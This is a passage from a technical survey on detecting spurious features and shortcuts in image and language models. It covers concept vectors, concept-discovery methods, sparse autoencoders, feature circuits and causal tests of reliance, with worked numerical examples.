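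The TCAV score depends only on the sign of $S$, not its size. In the earlier model with $f = 3\cdot\text{tag} + 1\cdot\text{lesion}$, the gradient is the same for every scan and positive for both features, so both get a score of 1. The tag would still get a score of 1 if its weight were 0.001. An auditor who wants to know how much a concept matters also has to look at the values of $S$.

Even a set of images with nothing in common produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random images each time, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This check removed a result in which "dotted" seemed important for recognising zebras. The method is still in use. *FastCAV* (2025) offers a more efficient way to compute the vectors and reports similar TCAV results on GoogleNet, an image network.

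To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture, and measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. TCAV scores closely followed these results. Fifty people using saliency maps instead identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

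The researchers also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2.

In both experiments the researchers knew which concepts to test. An auditor who tests only for the tag and brightness will learn nothing about a metal token that nobody thought of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) points out that the possible concepts are unlimited and that people may choose the wrong ones.

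### Finding concepts automatically

Ghorbani and colleagues' method, ACE, collects the concepts from the images themselves. It takes about 50 images of a class and cuts each into patches at three scales, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges each patch to the size the network expects, runs it through the network, and groups patches with similar activations. Each group becomes a concept, and TCAV ranks the concepts by importance.

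ACE ranked the players' jerseys above the ball as a concept for "basketball" in Inception-V3, a network trained on ImageNet. The researchers checked 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48. Nobody had to suspect jerseys beforehand, but a person still had to look at the patches and recognise what they showed.

ACE discards patches that don't fit well into any group. It would probably discard grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van, for example. This makes the groups tidier but could remove a rare spurious feature. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) criticise ACE for assigning each patch to a single concept and for filling the area around a patch with a plain colour, which may itself affect the activations.

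CRAFT uses ordinary rectangular crops and lets each crop contain several concepts. It stores the activations of the crops in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product is close to $A$:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2 .$$

The columns of $W$ are the concept vectors, and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept a crop contains. If two concepts have the vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1), a crop with activations (4, 3, 3) contains two units of the first and one of the second. When a concept is hard to interpret, the auditor can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer, where the network may still represent the concept's parts separately.

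Fel and colleagues rank the concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variation comes from each concept. They prefer this to TCAV's gradients, which are noisier in layers further from the output. They also choose images by the model's prediction instead of the true label, because looking only at correct answers can hide biases and failures. In their example, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". A heatmap didn't explain the mistake, but CRAFT's two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow.

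*Concept relevance propagation* extends the LRP heatmaps of the previous section. Image networks divide their layers into channels, each of which responds to one pattern anywhere in the image. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) run LRP backward from the output but block all the channels in a layer except one, which produces a separate heatmap for each channel. To interpret a channel, the auditor looks at the images in which it contributed most to the prediction, rather than those in which it was most active. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap was strongest at the head, but the separate heatmaps showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted plumage pattern.

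### Surveys of ImageNet classifiers

An auditor can also label each feature in a network's last layer before the output by looking at the images that activate it most. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) did this for 232 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network had 2,048 such features, so the paper ranked them for each class by average activation times output weight and kept the top five. Five crowd workers then looked at the five images that activated each feature most, along with heatmaps and versions of the images that exaggerated the feature, and voted on whether the feature was part of the object. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), covered the remaining classes.

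Singla and Feizi tested how much a network relied on a feature by adding noise to the part of the image that contained it. An ordinary network recognised drakes with 95.4% accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on features of the bird itself lowered it by at most 4.6. This shows that the network relied on the water, but not that water alone would make it predict "drake".

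Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for features that could trigger a class on their own. They multiply each last-layer activation by its weight for the class, which gives a list of contributions $\psi(x)$ that add up to the class score, apart from a constant. They then apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions $v_l$ along which these contributions vary most among the training images of the class. With $\bar\psi$ for the average list and $\mathbf{1}$ for a list of ones, component $l$ adds

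$$\alpha_l(x) = (\mathbf{1}\cdot v_l)\,\big(v_l\cdot(\psi(x)-\bar\psi)\big)$$

to the score. For example, suppose an image's contributions exceed the average by (3, 1), and the two directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). The components then add 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 and 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, which together make up the 4 points by which the image exceeds the average.

For each class, the team took the 128 components with the most variation and generated an image for each by changing a grey square to increase that component. They kept the ten components whose generated images the network most confidently assigned to the class. A person then inspected the remaining 10,000 components, taking about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. The person marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five strongest training images consistently showed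 the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly fell outside the object. This produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them, and 322 remained.

| | Features or components inspected | Judged spurious | Classes affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singla and Feizi | 1,160 | 160 | 93 of 232 |
| Singla and colleagues, including the 232 earlier classes | 5,000 | 630 | 357 of 1,000 |
| Neuhaus and colleagues | 10,000 | 322 | 233 of 1,000 |

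The counts differ partly because Neuhaus and colleagues used a stricter definition, so neither total is the number of shortcuts in ImageNet models.

To confirm their findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched 9 million photographs from another collection, OpenImages, for pictures showing the feature without the object. Four networks labelled bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves as "koala". Some of the feeder photographs showed a bee, which has its own ImageNet class, but the networks still predicted "hummingbird". Ordinary testing can't reveal this kind of error, because the ImageNet test set has no class for an empty feeder.

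The team then built a test set with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how often a network gives a real example of the class a higher probability than a photograph with only the feature. The network used for the search averaged 0.630, where 1 would mean no confusion. VOLO-D5, a more accurate network that wasn't used to choose the photographs, averaged 0.882. The team kept only photographs that at least two of four networks misclassified, so the test set shows that these features can trigger the wrong class, but not how often they do.

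How features are ranked affects which ones an auditor sees. Neuhaus and colleagues found that a feeder was visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training images, yet it was not among Singla and colleagues' top five features. If the feeder adds 4 points to the score in 15% of images and a beak adds 1 point in every image, the feeder ranks below the beak by average contribution (0.6 points versus 1) but above it by variation, because the beak's contribution never changes.

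Ranking by variation has a weakness that follows from the same arithmetic. If every sick scan carried the hospital tag and the tag always added the same amount, its contribution wouldn't vary within the class, so no component would show it. The auditor most needs help in this situation, when the data have no counterexamples.

Both teams also searched a substitute network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, because its features are easier to visualise. Many of these features also affected ordinary networks, but this search would miss a shortcut that only the audited model has. Singla and Feizi add that their method may miss signals that have no specific location in the image, such as a person's gender or race.

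### Concept bottleneck models

A developer can also build the concepts into the model. A *concept bottleneck model* first estimates a list of named concepts and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. A chest model might estimate "lesion", "fluid" and "enlarged heart" and compute the diagnosis from the three numbers. The hospital isn't on the list, but it could still affect the diagnosis by influencing those estimates.

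Information about the hospital can still leak through. The model might estimate "lesion" at 0.91 for scans from hospital A and 0.89 for scans from hospital B. Both numbers indicate a lesion, but the final stage can use the difference to identify the hospital. Training the two stages together encourages this, because any extra information that helps predict the label reduces the training error. Rounding the estimates to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but the model could still encode the hospital in a concept that matters little for the diagnosis.

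Rounding doesn't help if the part of the model that estimates "lesion" has learned to detect the tag. In the two-hospital data, the tag would give the right value for "lesion" about 98% of the time. The model would report a lesion in a healthy patient from hospital A, and a doctor reading the list of concepts would see a plausible reason for the wrong diagnosis.

### When the concept classifier learns a shortcut

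The linear classifiers behind concept vectors can make the same mistake. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this on 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, a standard image network. For "horse", they trained an ordinary concept classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They collected 50 other images without horses that it wrongly classified as containing one, then trained a second classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.

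The second classifier never saw a horse in training. Across the 148 concepts, classifiers trained this way still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a vector represents the intended concept, although researchers often rely on it.

The two vectors for each concept also had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the accuracy of ordinary concept vectors comes from spurious correlations. But some of the similarity arises because the first classifier selected the examples for the second. Some false positives may also share real features with the concept,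 as a cow does with a horse.

A separate check supports their conclusion more directly. When the team replaced the background of each test image with a random one, the accuracy of ordinary concept classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, barely above guessing. The unnatural look of the edited images may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the accuracy of classifiers trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63% to 59% on the same kind of images.

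Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose this accuracy on swapped backgrounds as a routine test of concept vectors, together with several others:

- A *segmentation score* measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from the object itself. If positive contributions inside the object's outline add up to 2 and those outside add up to 8, the score is 0.2. Ordinary concept classifiers averaged 0.16. An auditor should compare the score with the share of the image that the object fills.
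- *Concept localisation maps* show where in an image the concept classifier finds its evidence. For "building", they often highlighted an upper corner, possibly because the classifier was checking for sky.
- *Augmentation robustness* measures how far the activations move along the concept vector when someone flips the image, removes its colour, adds noise or changes the background. The score is 1 if they don't move along it at all. But a random direction in a layer with 100,000 activations would score above 0.99, so a high value doesn't show that the vector means anything.

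Forcing the classifier to use the same weights everywhere in the image improved most of these measures, and so did training on outlines. None of the vectors fully matched its concept.

A poor concept vector can cause a false positive in TCAV. Suppose a layer has one activation for the tag and one for the lesion, and the model uses only the lesion, so its gradient is (0, 1). The auditor draws tagged and untagged scans from the two-hospital data. About 98% of the tagged scans show a lesion, compared with 2% of the untagged ones. If the auditor computes the concept vector by subtracting the average untagged activations from the average tagged ones, a common alternative to fitting a classifier, the result is (1, 0.96). The model's score rises along this direction for every scan, so the tag gets a TCAV score of 1 even though the model ignores it. Repeating the test with new random samples won't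 correct the error, because the tag and lesion are correlated in every sample.

The auditor can avoid this by pasting the tag onto copies of untagged scans and comparing each copy with its original. The two sets then differ only in the tag, so the vector becomes (1, 0), and the model's score doesn't change along it. The fine texture that a scanner leaves in an image is much harder to add or remove than a tag.

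## Searching for candidates with sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It learns this dictionary from the activations alone, without labels, a list of concepts, or the example images or patches that concept methods need. An auditor can rank the features by their effect on a decision and check the list for any that are irrelevant to the task.

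### How an SAE splits an activation

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations $x$ of one layer as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x).$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input, which is zero for most entries of the dictionary. An *SAE feature* is one such direction together with its strength. The offset $b$ is the same for every input, and the error $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. If $\hat x$ is the reconstruction without the error, training minimises

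$$\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|,$$

averaged over many inputs. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

Suppose a layer has two activations, which equal (1.2, 1.7) for some scan, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce the activations exactly, with strengths 1.2 and 1.7. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29. The third direction alone, with strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is then 0.01 and the penalty 0.2, for a loss of 0.21, so training favours the description that uses only one direction. Real dictionaries contain many more features than the layer has activations. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many.

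The penalty also pulls the strengths of genuine features below their best values. *TopK* SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty. Instead, they keep the $k$ largest strengths on each input and set the rest to zero.

### Giving a feature a name

SAE features are numbered but not labeled, so the auditor works out what a feature represents by looking for what its most strongly activating inputs have in common. The auditor can also check which outputs the feature promotes. If a linear output layer follows, the dot product of the feature's direction and the weights for "sick" is the amount that one unit of the feature adds to that score. For the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the weights (2, 1), this is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. A feature that activates on corner tags and promotes "sick" is an obvious candidate for a spurious feature.

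The names given to sparse autoencoder features are approximate. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) found a feature that fired mainly on the housings under an aircraft's wing flaps, but also on parts of the fuselage. Even when the inputs that activate a feature most strongly share a clear pattern, those that activate it weakly may not.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, test their feature descriptions on new examples. One language model writes a description from five examples in which the feature is strong, and a second uses the description to judge whether the feature is present in each of 300 others. They keep the feature only if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual strength in those 300 examples.

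### Ranking features by their effect on a decision

Because a strong feature need not affect the diagnosis, Marks and colleagues rank features by their *indirect effect*, the change in the model's output when somebody changes one feature and lets the rest of the network run on. Let $m$ be a number computed from the output, such as the score for "sick" minus the score for "healthy", and let $a$ be the feature's strength. For a pair of inputs,

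$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}),$$

where $a_{\text{patch}}$ is the strength that the feature has on the second input. In their example the two inputs are "The teacher" and "The teachers", and $m$ compares the model's log probabilities for "are" and "is". An auditor who suspects nothing in particular has no such pairs, and can set $a_{\text{patch}}$ to zero instead, which measures the effect of deleting the feature.

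Computing this exactly takes a separate run for every feature, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, by assuming that the output changes in a straight line:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

The more accurate estimate borrows the idea of integrated gradients and averages the gradient over $N$ points between the two strengths:

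$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_a m\Big|_{\frac{k}{N}a_{\text{clean}} + \left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)a_{\text{patch}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

Suppose the output depends on the tag feature as $m = 4a - a^2$ and the feature's strength on a scan is 1. Deleting the feature lowers $m$ from 3 to 0, so the true effect is −3. The gradient at $a = 1$ is 2, so the one-step estimate is −2. The second method, with $N = 10$, averages gradients that run from 4 down to 2.2, which gives −3.1. Marks and colleagues found the one-step estimate accurate for most features but too small in the earliest parts of the network. They used the second method with ten points because their model was small enough to make the extra computation practical.

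When the auditor sets features to zero, neither estimate gives a score to a feature that is absent from the scan. Attribution maps with a zero baseline have the same limitation.

### From ranked features to a circuit

A *feature circuit* shows how the highest-ranked features affect one another. Marks and colleagues keep every feature and error term whose indirect effect exceeds a threshold. They then estimate how much of the effect of each feature or error term passes through each later one, and connect the two if that amount exceeds a second threshold. These connections can show that a feature's name is misleading. If a feature that looks like "enlarged heart" drives a diagnosis but gets most of its strength from a feature for the hospital tag, the circuit will show the link.

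Two measurements indicate whether a circuit $C$ accounts for what the whole model $M$ does. For *faithfulness*, the researchers set everything outside the circuit to its average value and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every component at its average. If the full model scores 5, the fully averaged model 1 and the circuit 4.2, faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8. For *completeness*, they keep everything except the circuit and compute the same ratio. A result near 0 means that the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit, while a high one means that the circuit has left out another route to the answer.

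In 2024 the team applied this method to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model that was very small even then. A feature circuit with fewer than 100 items explained most of the behaviour, while a circuit built from individual neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating a few items from the feature circuit destroyed the model's performance, whereas doing the same damage with neurons required ablating hundreds.

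The comparison is biased in favour of the SAE because some of the 100 items were error terms. Each error term is a whole vector of activations that nobody can interpret, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that counting one against a single neuron is unfair. When they removed the error terms from the network's main pathway, performance fell severely. The circuit they described in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…", had 86 items and a faithfulness of 0.21, so a circuit small enough for a person to read may leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

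Marks and colleagues also used the ranking to find and delete gender features in a classifier meant to recognise professions. They call this procedure SHIFT.

### What has turned up without a named suspect

Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained a TopK SAE on Grounding DINO, a model that locates objects in photographs. Without looking for hands in particular, they examined the 64 detected objects that most activated each feature and found a feature that fired on hands. It was often active when the model predicted a knife or a mobile phone, including in images where the object was absent or hard to make out.

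The finding makes the hand feature a good candidate for a spurious feature, but it is weak evidence that the model relies on it. People usually hold knives and phones, so a feature for hands would be active near these objects even in a model that recognised them properly. The examples without a visible object are more suggestive, but the researchers would have to remove the feature from the model, or the hand from the images, to learn whether the detections depend on it.

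Movva and colleagues searched preference data, the records of which of two answers people liked better. Developers train language models on these choices, so a model can learn whatever incidental habits the voters had. The team converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained an SAE on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair. The dictionary had only 32 entries, with four active per pair on average. For each feature $j$ they then fitted

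$$\Pr(\text{first answer wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's strength, $\ell$ is the difference in length and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a probability. Including length keeps the method from rediscovering, under many names, that people prefer longer answers.

On LMArena, a website where users compare answers from different models, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points. In another dataset, Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainable or eco-friendly options lowered the chance of winning by 34 points. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 significant features as helpful. When the team relabelled the LMArena examples that rewarded harmful answers over refusals, a safety score for models trained on the data rose by 37%, with no loss of general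 performance.

This SAE did not use activations from a model trained on the preferences, so it finds candidate features in the data rather than shortcuts in a model.

*Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a similar success. The team wanted to detect harmful requests to a language model, and took the harmful and harmless examples from different datasets. SAE features exposed formatting differences between the datasets, such as prompts that ended in brackets. A classifier could have used these differences to tell the datasets apart without detecting harm, so the team removed them before continuing.

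### What the dictionary leaves out

In the 2024 study, the SAEs left between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Even a small unexplained share can matter, because variance doesn't measure importance to a decision. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 10 and adds 0.1 points per unit to the score, while another has a standard deviation of 1 and adds 3 points per unit. The second moves the score three times as much as the first but accounts for only about 1% of the variance, so an SAE that explained 99% of the variance could omit it.

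Ranking the error terms alongside the features shows the auditor when something the features don't capture has a large effect, though not what it is. Smith and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE reconstructions did significantly worse on new kinds of data than classifiers trained on the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee the right features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance.

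Correlated features are a problem for an auditor. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), SAE features absorbed part of any other feature that tended to occur with them. A training objective that penalizes total feature strength can encourage this. If the tag and the lesion always appear together and each contributes one unit along its own axis, two separate features have a total strength of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal, (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41. The objective therefore favors one feature for "tag and lesion", and an auditor who inspects it sees scans with lesions and may overlook the tag. Training the SAE on a wider collection of scans could separate the two, but only if some scans show one without the other. These scans would not need diagnoses.

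Better training may reduce the mixing. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes a method that beat standard SAEs on a benchmark using Pythia-160M. The benchmark deletes the features for a spurious attribute, such as gender, and then tests the classifier on balanced data.

### Features that change with the random seed

An SAE starts training from random numbers, and a different start, or *seed*, produces a different dictionary. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters for two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. He trained five SAEs in each of three settings and paired features from different SAEs by the similarity of their directions. He then removed each member of a pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, a pair passes when

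$$\frac{\sum\lVert \delta' - \delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert \delta\rVert^2} \le 0.25 .$$

A second change in the same direction but half the size just passes.

| Setting | Features active per image patch | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 70% | 58% |

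Li chose the limit of 0.25 himself. Doubling it to 0.5 raises the lowest share of passing pairs to 16% and the highest to 75%, so the broad result doesn't depend on that choice. None of the pairs passed when he shuffled the matches.

A feature that fails this test may still be real, because removing it still has the effect that the auditor measured. Training a different SAE doesn't change the image model, only how the dictionary divides up the activations. Li tested whether one feature had split into several by fitting combinations of features from the second SAE, but these reproduced hardly any more of the effects.

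For an audit, the main consequence is that one SAE can miss a shortcut that another would show. Training several and pooling their candidates lowers this risk. Li also offers a way to see which candidates recur that takes little compute. It compares what two features add at the layer itself, without running the rest of the model. On the first set of test images, this comparison disagreed with the full test on at most 1.3% of pairs.

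### Features that do nothing when removed

If an auditor deletes the SAE feature whose direction is most similar to a concept vector for the hospital tag and the diagnosis doesn't change, the model may still be using the tag, because the deleted feature may not fire when the tag is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy model that squeezes 32 known concepts into eight activations and represents 22 of them well. A good SAE had a close match for all 22, but two of the matching features never fired when their concept was present, even though their directions had cosine similarities above 0.999 with the concepts' directions.

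The toy model had stored certain concepts as opposite ends of the same line. The SAE learned one feature for the line, and because feature activations cannot be negative, the feature fired for one concept and stayed at zero for the other. Deleting the feature therefore changed nothing for the second concept. Bal could still alter the model's output for that concept by forcing the feature on, so the direction did matter.

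In a deliberately poor SAE, 3 of 18 matches were silent. The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, up to 77%, but that counts 17 of 22 nearest matches in an earlier run, and only one of those 17 was similar enough to meet Bal's own standard for a match. In an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model, he found one silent feature among seven matches. These samples are too small to give a rate for real models, but they justify checking that a feature fires on inputs containing the concept before treating its deletion as a test.

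Features that do fire may also have little effect on their own. Sharma trained a classifier that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and trained an SAE with 8,192 features on its final activations. He picked eight features that seemed to represent parts such as landing gear, cockpits and windows, and took the 50 image patches where each feature was strongest. Blurring the area around these patches changed 22% of the predictions, compared with 4.5% for random areas of the same images. Setting the feature to zero throughout the image changed no predictions, and lowered the score for the correct aircraft by an average of 0.098, compared with 4.5 for blurring.

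Sharma's explanation is that the classifier spreads its evidence over many features, so no single one is decisive. The comparison is uneven, because a blur removes everything in an area, including what dozens of other features encode. He also chose the eight features for their appearance and variety, whereas Marks and colleagues chose theirs by indirect effect, and removing a few of those did destroy the behaviour. The aircraft result is therefore a better argument against trusting features because their pictures are recognisable than against ranking features by effect. It also means that an auditor who deletes one tag feature and sees no change should delete the related ones together before ruling out a shortcut.

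### Chance findings among thousands of features

With 32,768 features and the usual 5% significance level, about 1,600 would appear related to any label by luck alone. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The method gives each feature a *knockoff*, an artificial copy with the same correlations to the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives both sets. If $\beta_j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ are the weights it gives feature $j$ and its knockoff, the feature's statistic is

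$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

For a feature that carries no information, a positive $W_j$ is as likely as a negative one. The number of features below $-t$ therefore estimates how many above $t$ are there by luck, and the method chooses the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q .$$

Enkhbayar applied this method to 512 features of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. At $q = 0.1$ it selected 129 features. At most 11 features can therefore have fallen below $-t$, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio to 0.101, above the limit.

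The test doesn't support the paper's description of the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, because a feature can miss the threshold when its signal is weak or when another feature carries the same information. The guarantee also assumes that the knockoffs imitate the features' true distribution, which Enkhbayar approximates with a Gaussian. He kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation, which could discard the feature for a rare watermark before the test begins.

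False discovery control can shorten the list of candidates by screening out features that appear to predict the label only by chance, but it can't separate spurious features from valid ones. A hospital tag really does predict the label in the available data, so a sound test should keep it along with the lesion.

### Whether a simpler probe would do

The linear classifiers behind concept vectors are also called *linear probes*, and they take far less compute to train than an SAE. Smith and colleagues compared the two at recognising harmful requests in Gemma 2, a Google language model. They expected SAE features to do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to rely on minor coincidences.

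Instead, ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on new datasets and new ways of disguising a request. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, but about 20 together could. Those features did well on similar test data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Retraining the SAE on conversations closed about half the gap. The team then gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

The comparison favours the probes in one respect, because Smith and colleagues had already used SAE features to clean up the formatting differences, which the ordinary probes might otherwise have exploited. They point this out, but think they could plausibly have found the differences without an SAE, given more time.

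Defenders of SAEs reply that detecting harmful requests is the wrong test, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues took this position in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Smith and colleagues partly agree, and still expect SAEs to help explore unexplained failures. A linear probe needs labelled examples of a property, so it cannot be trained to detect a hospital tag that nobody has noticed.

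A probe trained on the task's own labels can also expose a spurious feature if someone examines the inputs it scores highest, which weakens the case for using SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) at first found SAEs promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, but then got similar results with simple methods that didn't use SAEs. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes the same pattern across the project, with early gains disappearing once they had worked hard on the alternative. An auditor who already has an SAE for the model can read its top-ranked features with little extra effort. Training one for this purpose is harder to justify until someone shows that it finds shortcuts that a probe and a few hours of looking at examples would miss.

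## Testing whether the model relies on a candidate

A corner tag highlighted on a heatmap, or an SAE feature that activates on hands, is only a candidate until the auditor shows that the model relies on it. Auditors often settle for evidence of something weaker than reliance.

### Correlation, representation and use

An auditor might claim that a hospital tag correlates with the label, that the model represents the tag, or that the model uses it. The auditor can test the first claim by counting scans, and the second by training a linear probe to detect the tag from the model's activations. The third claim is causal, so the auditor has to change the tag, or the model's internal representation of it, and see whether the diagnosis changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes this selective removal or change of information as the most common test of whether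 a model uses it.

A model can represent a feature that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still distinguish past from present in other sentences with about 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did about as well on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represented words before training began. With random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on one type of model fell from 82% to 61%. Medical classifiers often start from pretrained networks too, so they may also pick up information they don't need.

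Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested whether models that encode a feature equally well also rely on it equally. They trained some models to detect fluid around the lungs using a dataset in which the sick patients were about 11 years older than the healthy ones, and others using a dataset in which the ages matched. From each group they picked models that encoded age equally well, so that a probe could estimate it to within about nine years. Performance differed by 1.6% per decade of a patient's age among the models trained on matched ages, and by 47% among the others. The probe's result was the same for both groups, so an auditor could not have used it to identify the models whose performance varied so much with age.

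The team tested whether the models relied on age by training 125 models per dataset, pushing them to encode age to varying degrees, and checking whether the disparity changed with the encoding. The disparity changed strongly in the dataset with the age gap, weakly in the original data, and not detectably in the dataset with matched ages. This test requires control over training, so it suits a developer better than an outside auditor.

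How well a probe recovers a feature doesn't show whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, a probe could recover little about the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping in activations from another image changed the model's answer. In the final layer, the count was easy to recover, but swapping had no effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise.

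### Adding the feature to an input

The most direct test adds the feature to inputs that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn it into a number, the *spurious score*. Let $f(x)$ be the label that the model gives input $x$, let $j$ be the class linked to the feature, and let $x + c$ be the same input with the feature added. The score is

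$$\text{SC}_{c,j} = \Pr_{x\,:\,f(x)\neq j}\big[\,f(x+c)=j\,\big],$$

where $x$ ranges over inputs without the feature. Suppose an auditor finds 400 scans that lack hospital A's tag and that the model labels "healthy". If pasting on the tag turns 360 of them into "sick", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if it scores above 0.85 for any of the features they planted, and normal if it scores below 0.1 for all of them and for every class. Their scheme has no name for a model in between.

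The auditor makes the counterexamples by hand, so the test works even when every sick scan in the data has the tag and no healthy scan does. But it counts only changes of label. Take a model that computes

$$f = 1\cdot\text{tag} + 3\cdot\text{lesion}$$

and reports "sick" above 2. Adding the tag to a scan without a lesion raises the total from 0 to 1, so no label changes and the spurious score is 0. A faint lesion that counts as half would give 1.5 points without the tag and 2.5 with it, and there the tag decides the diagnosis. The auditor should therefore record how far the output moves as well as how often the label switches.

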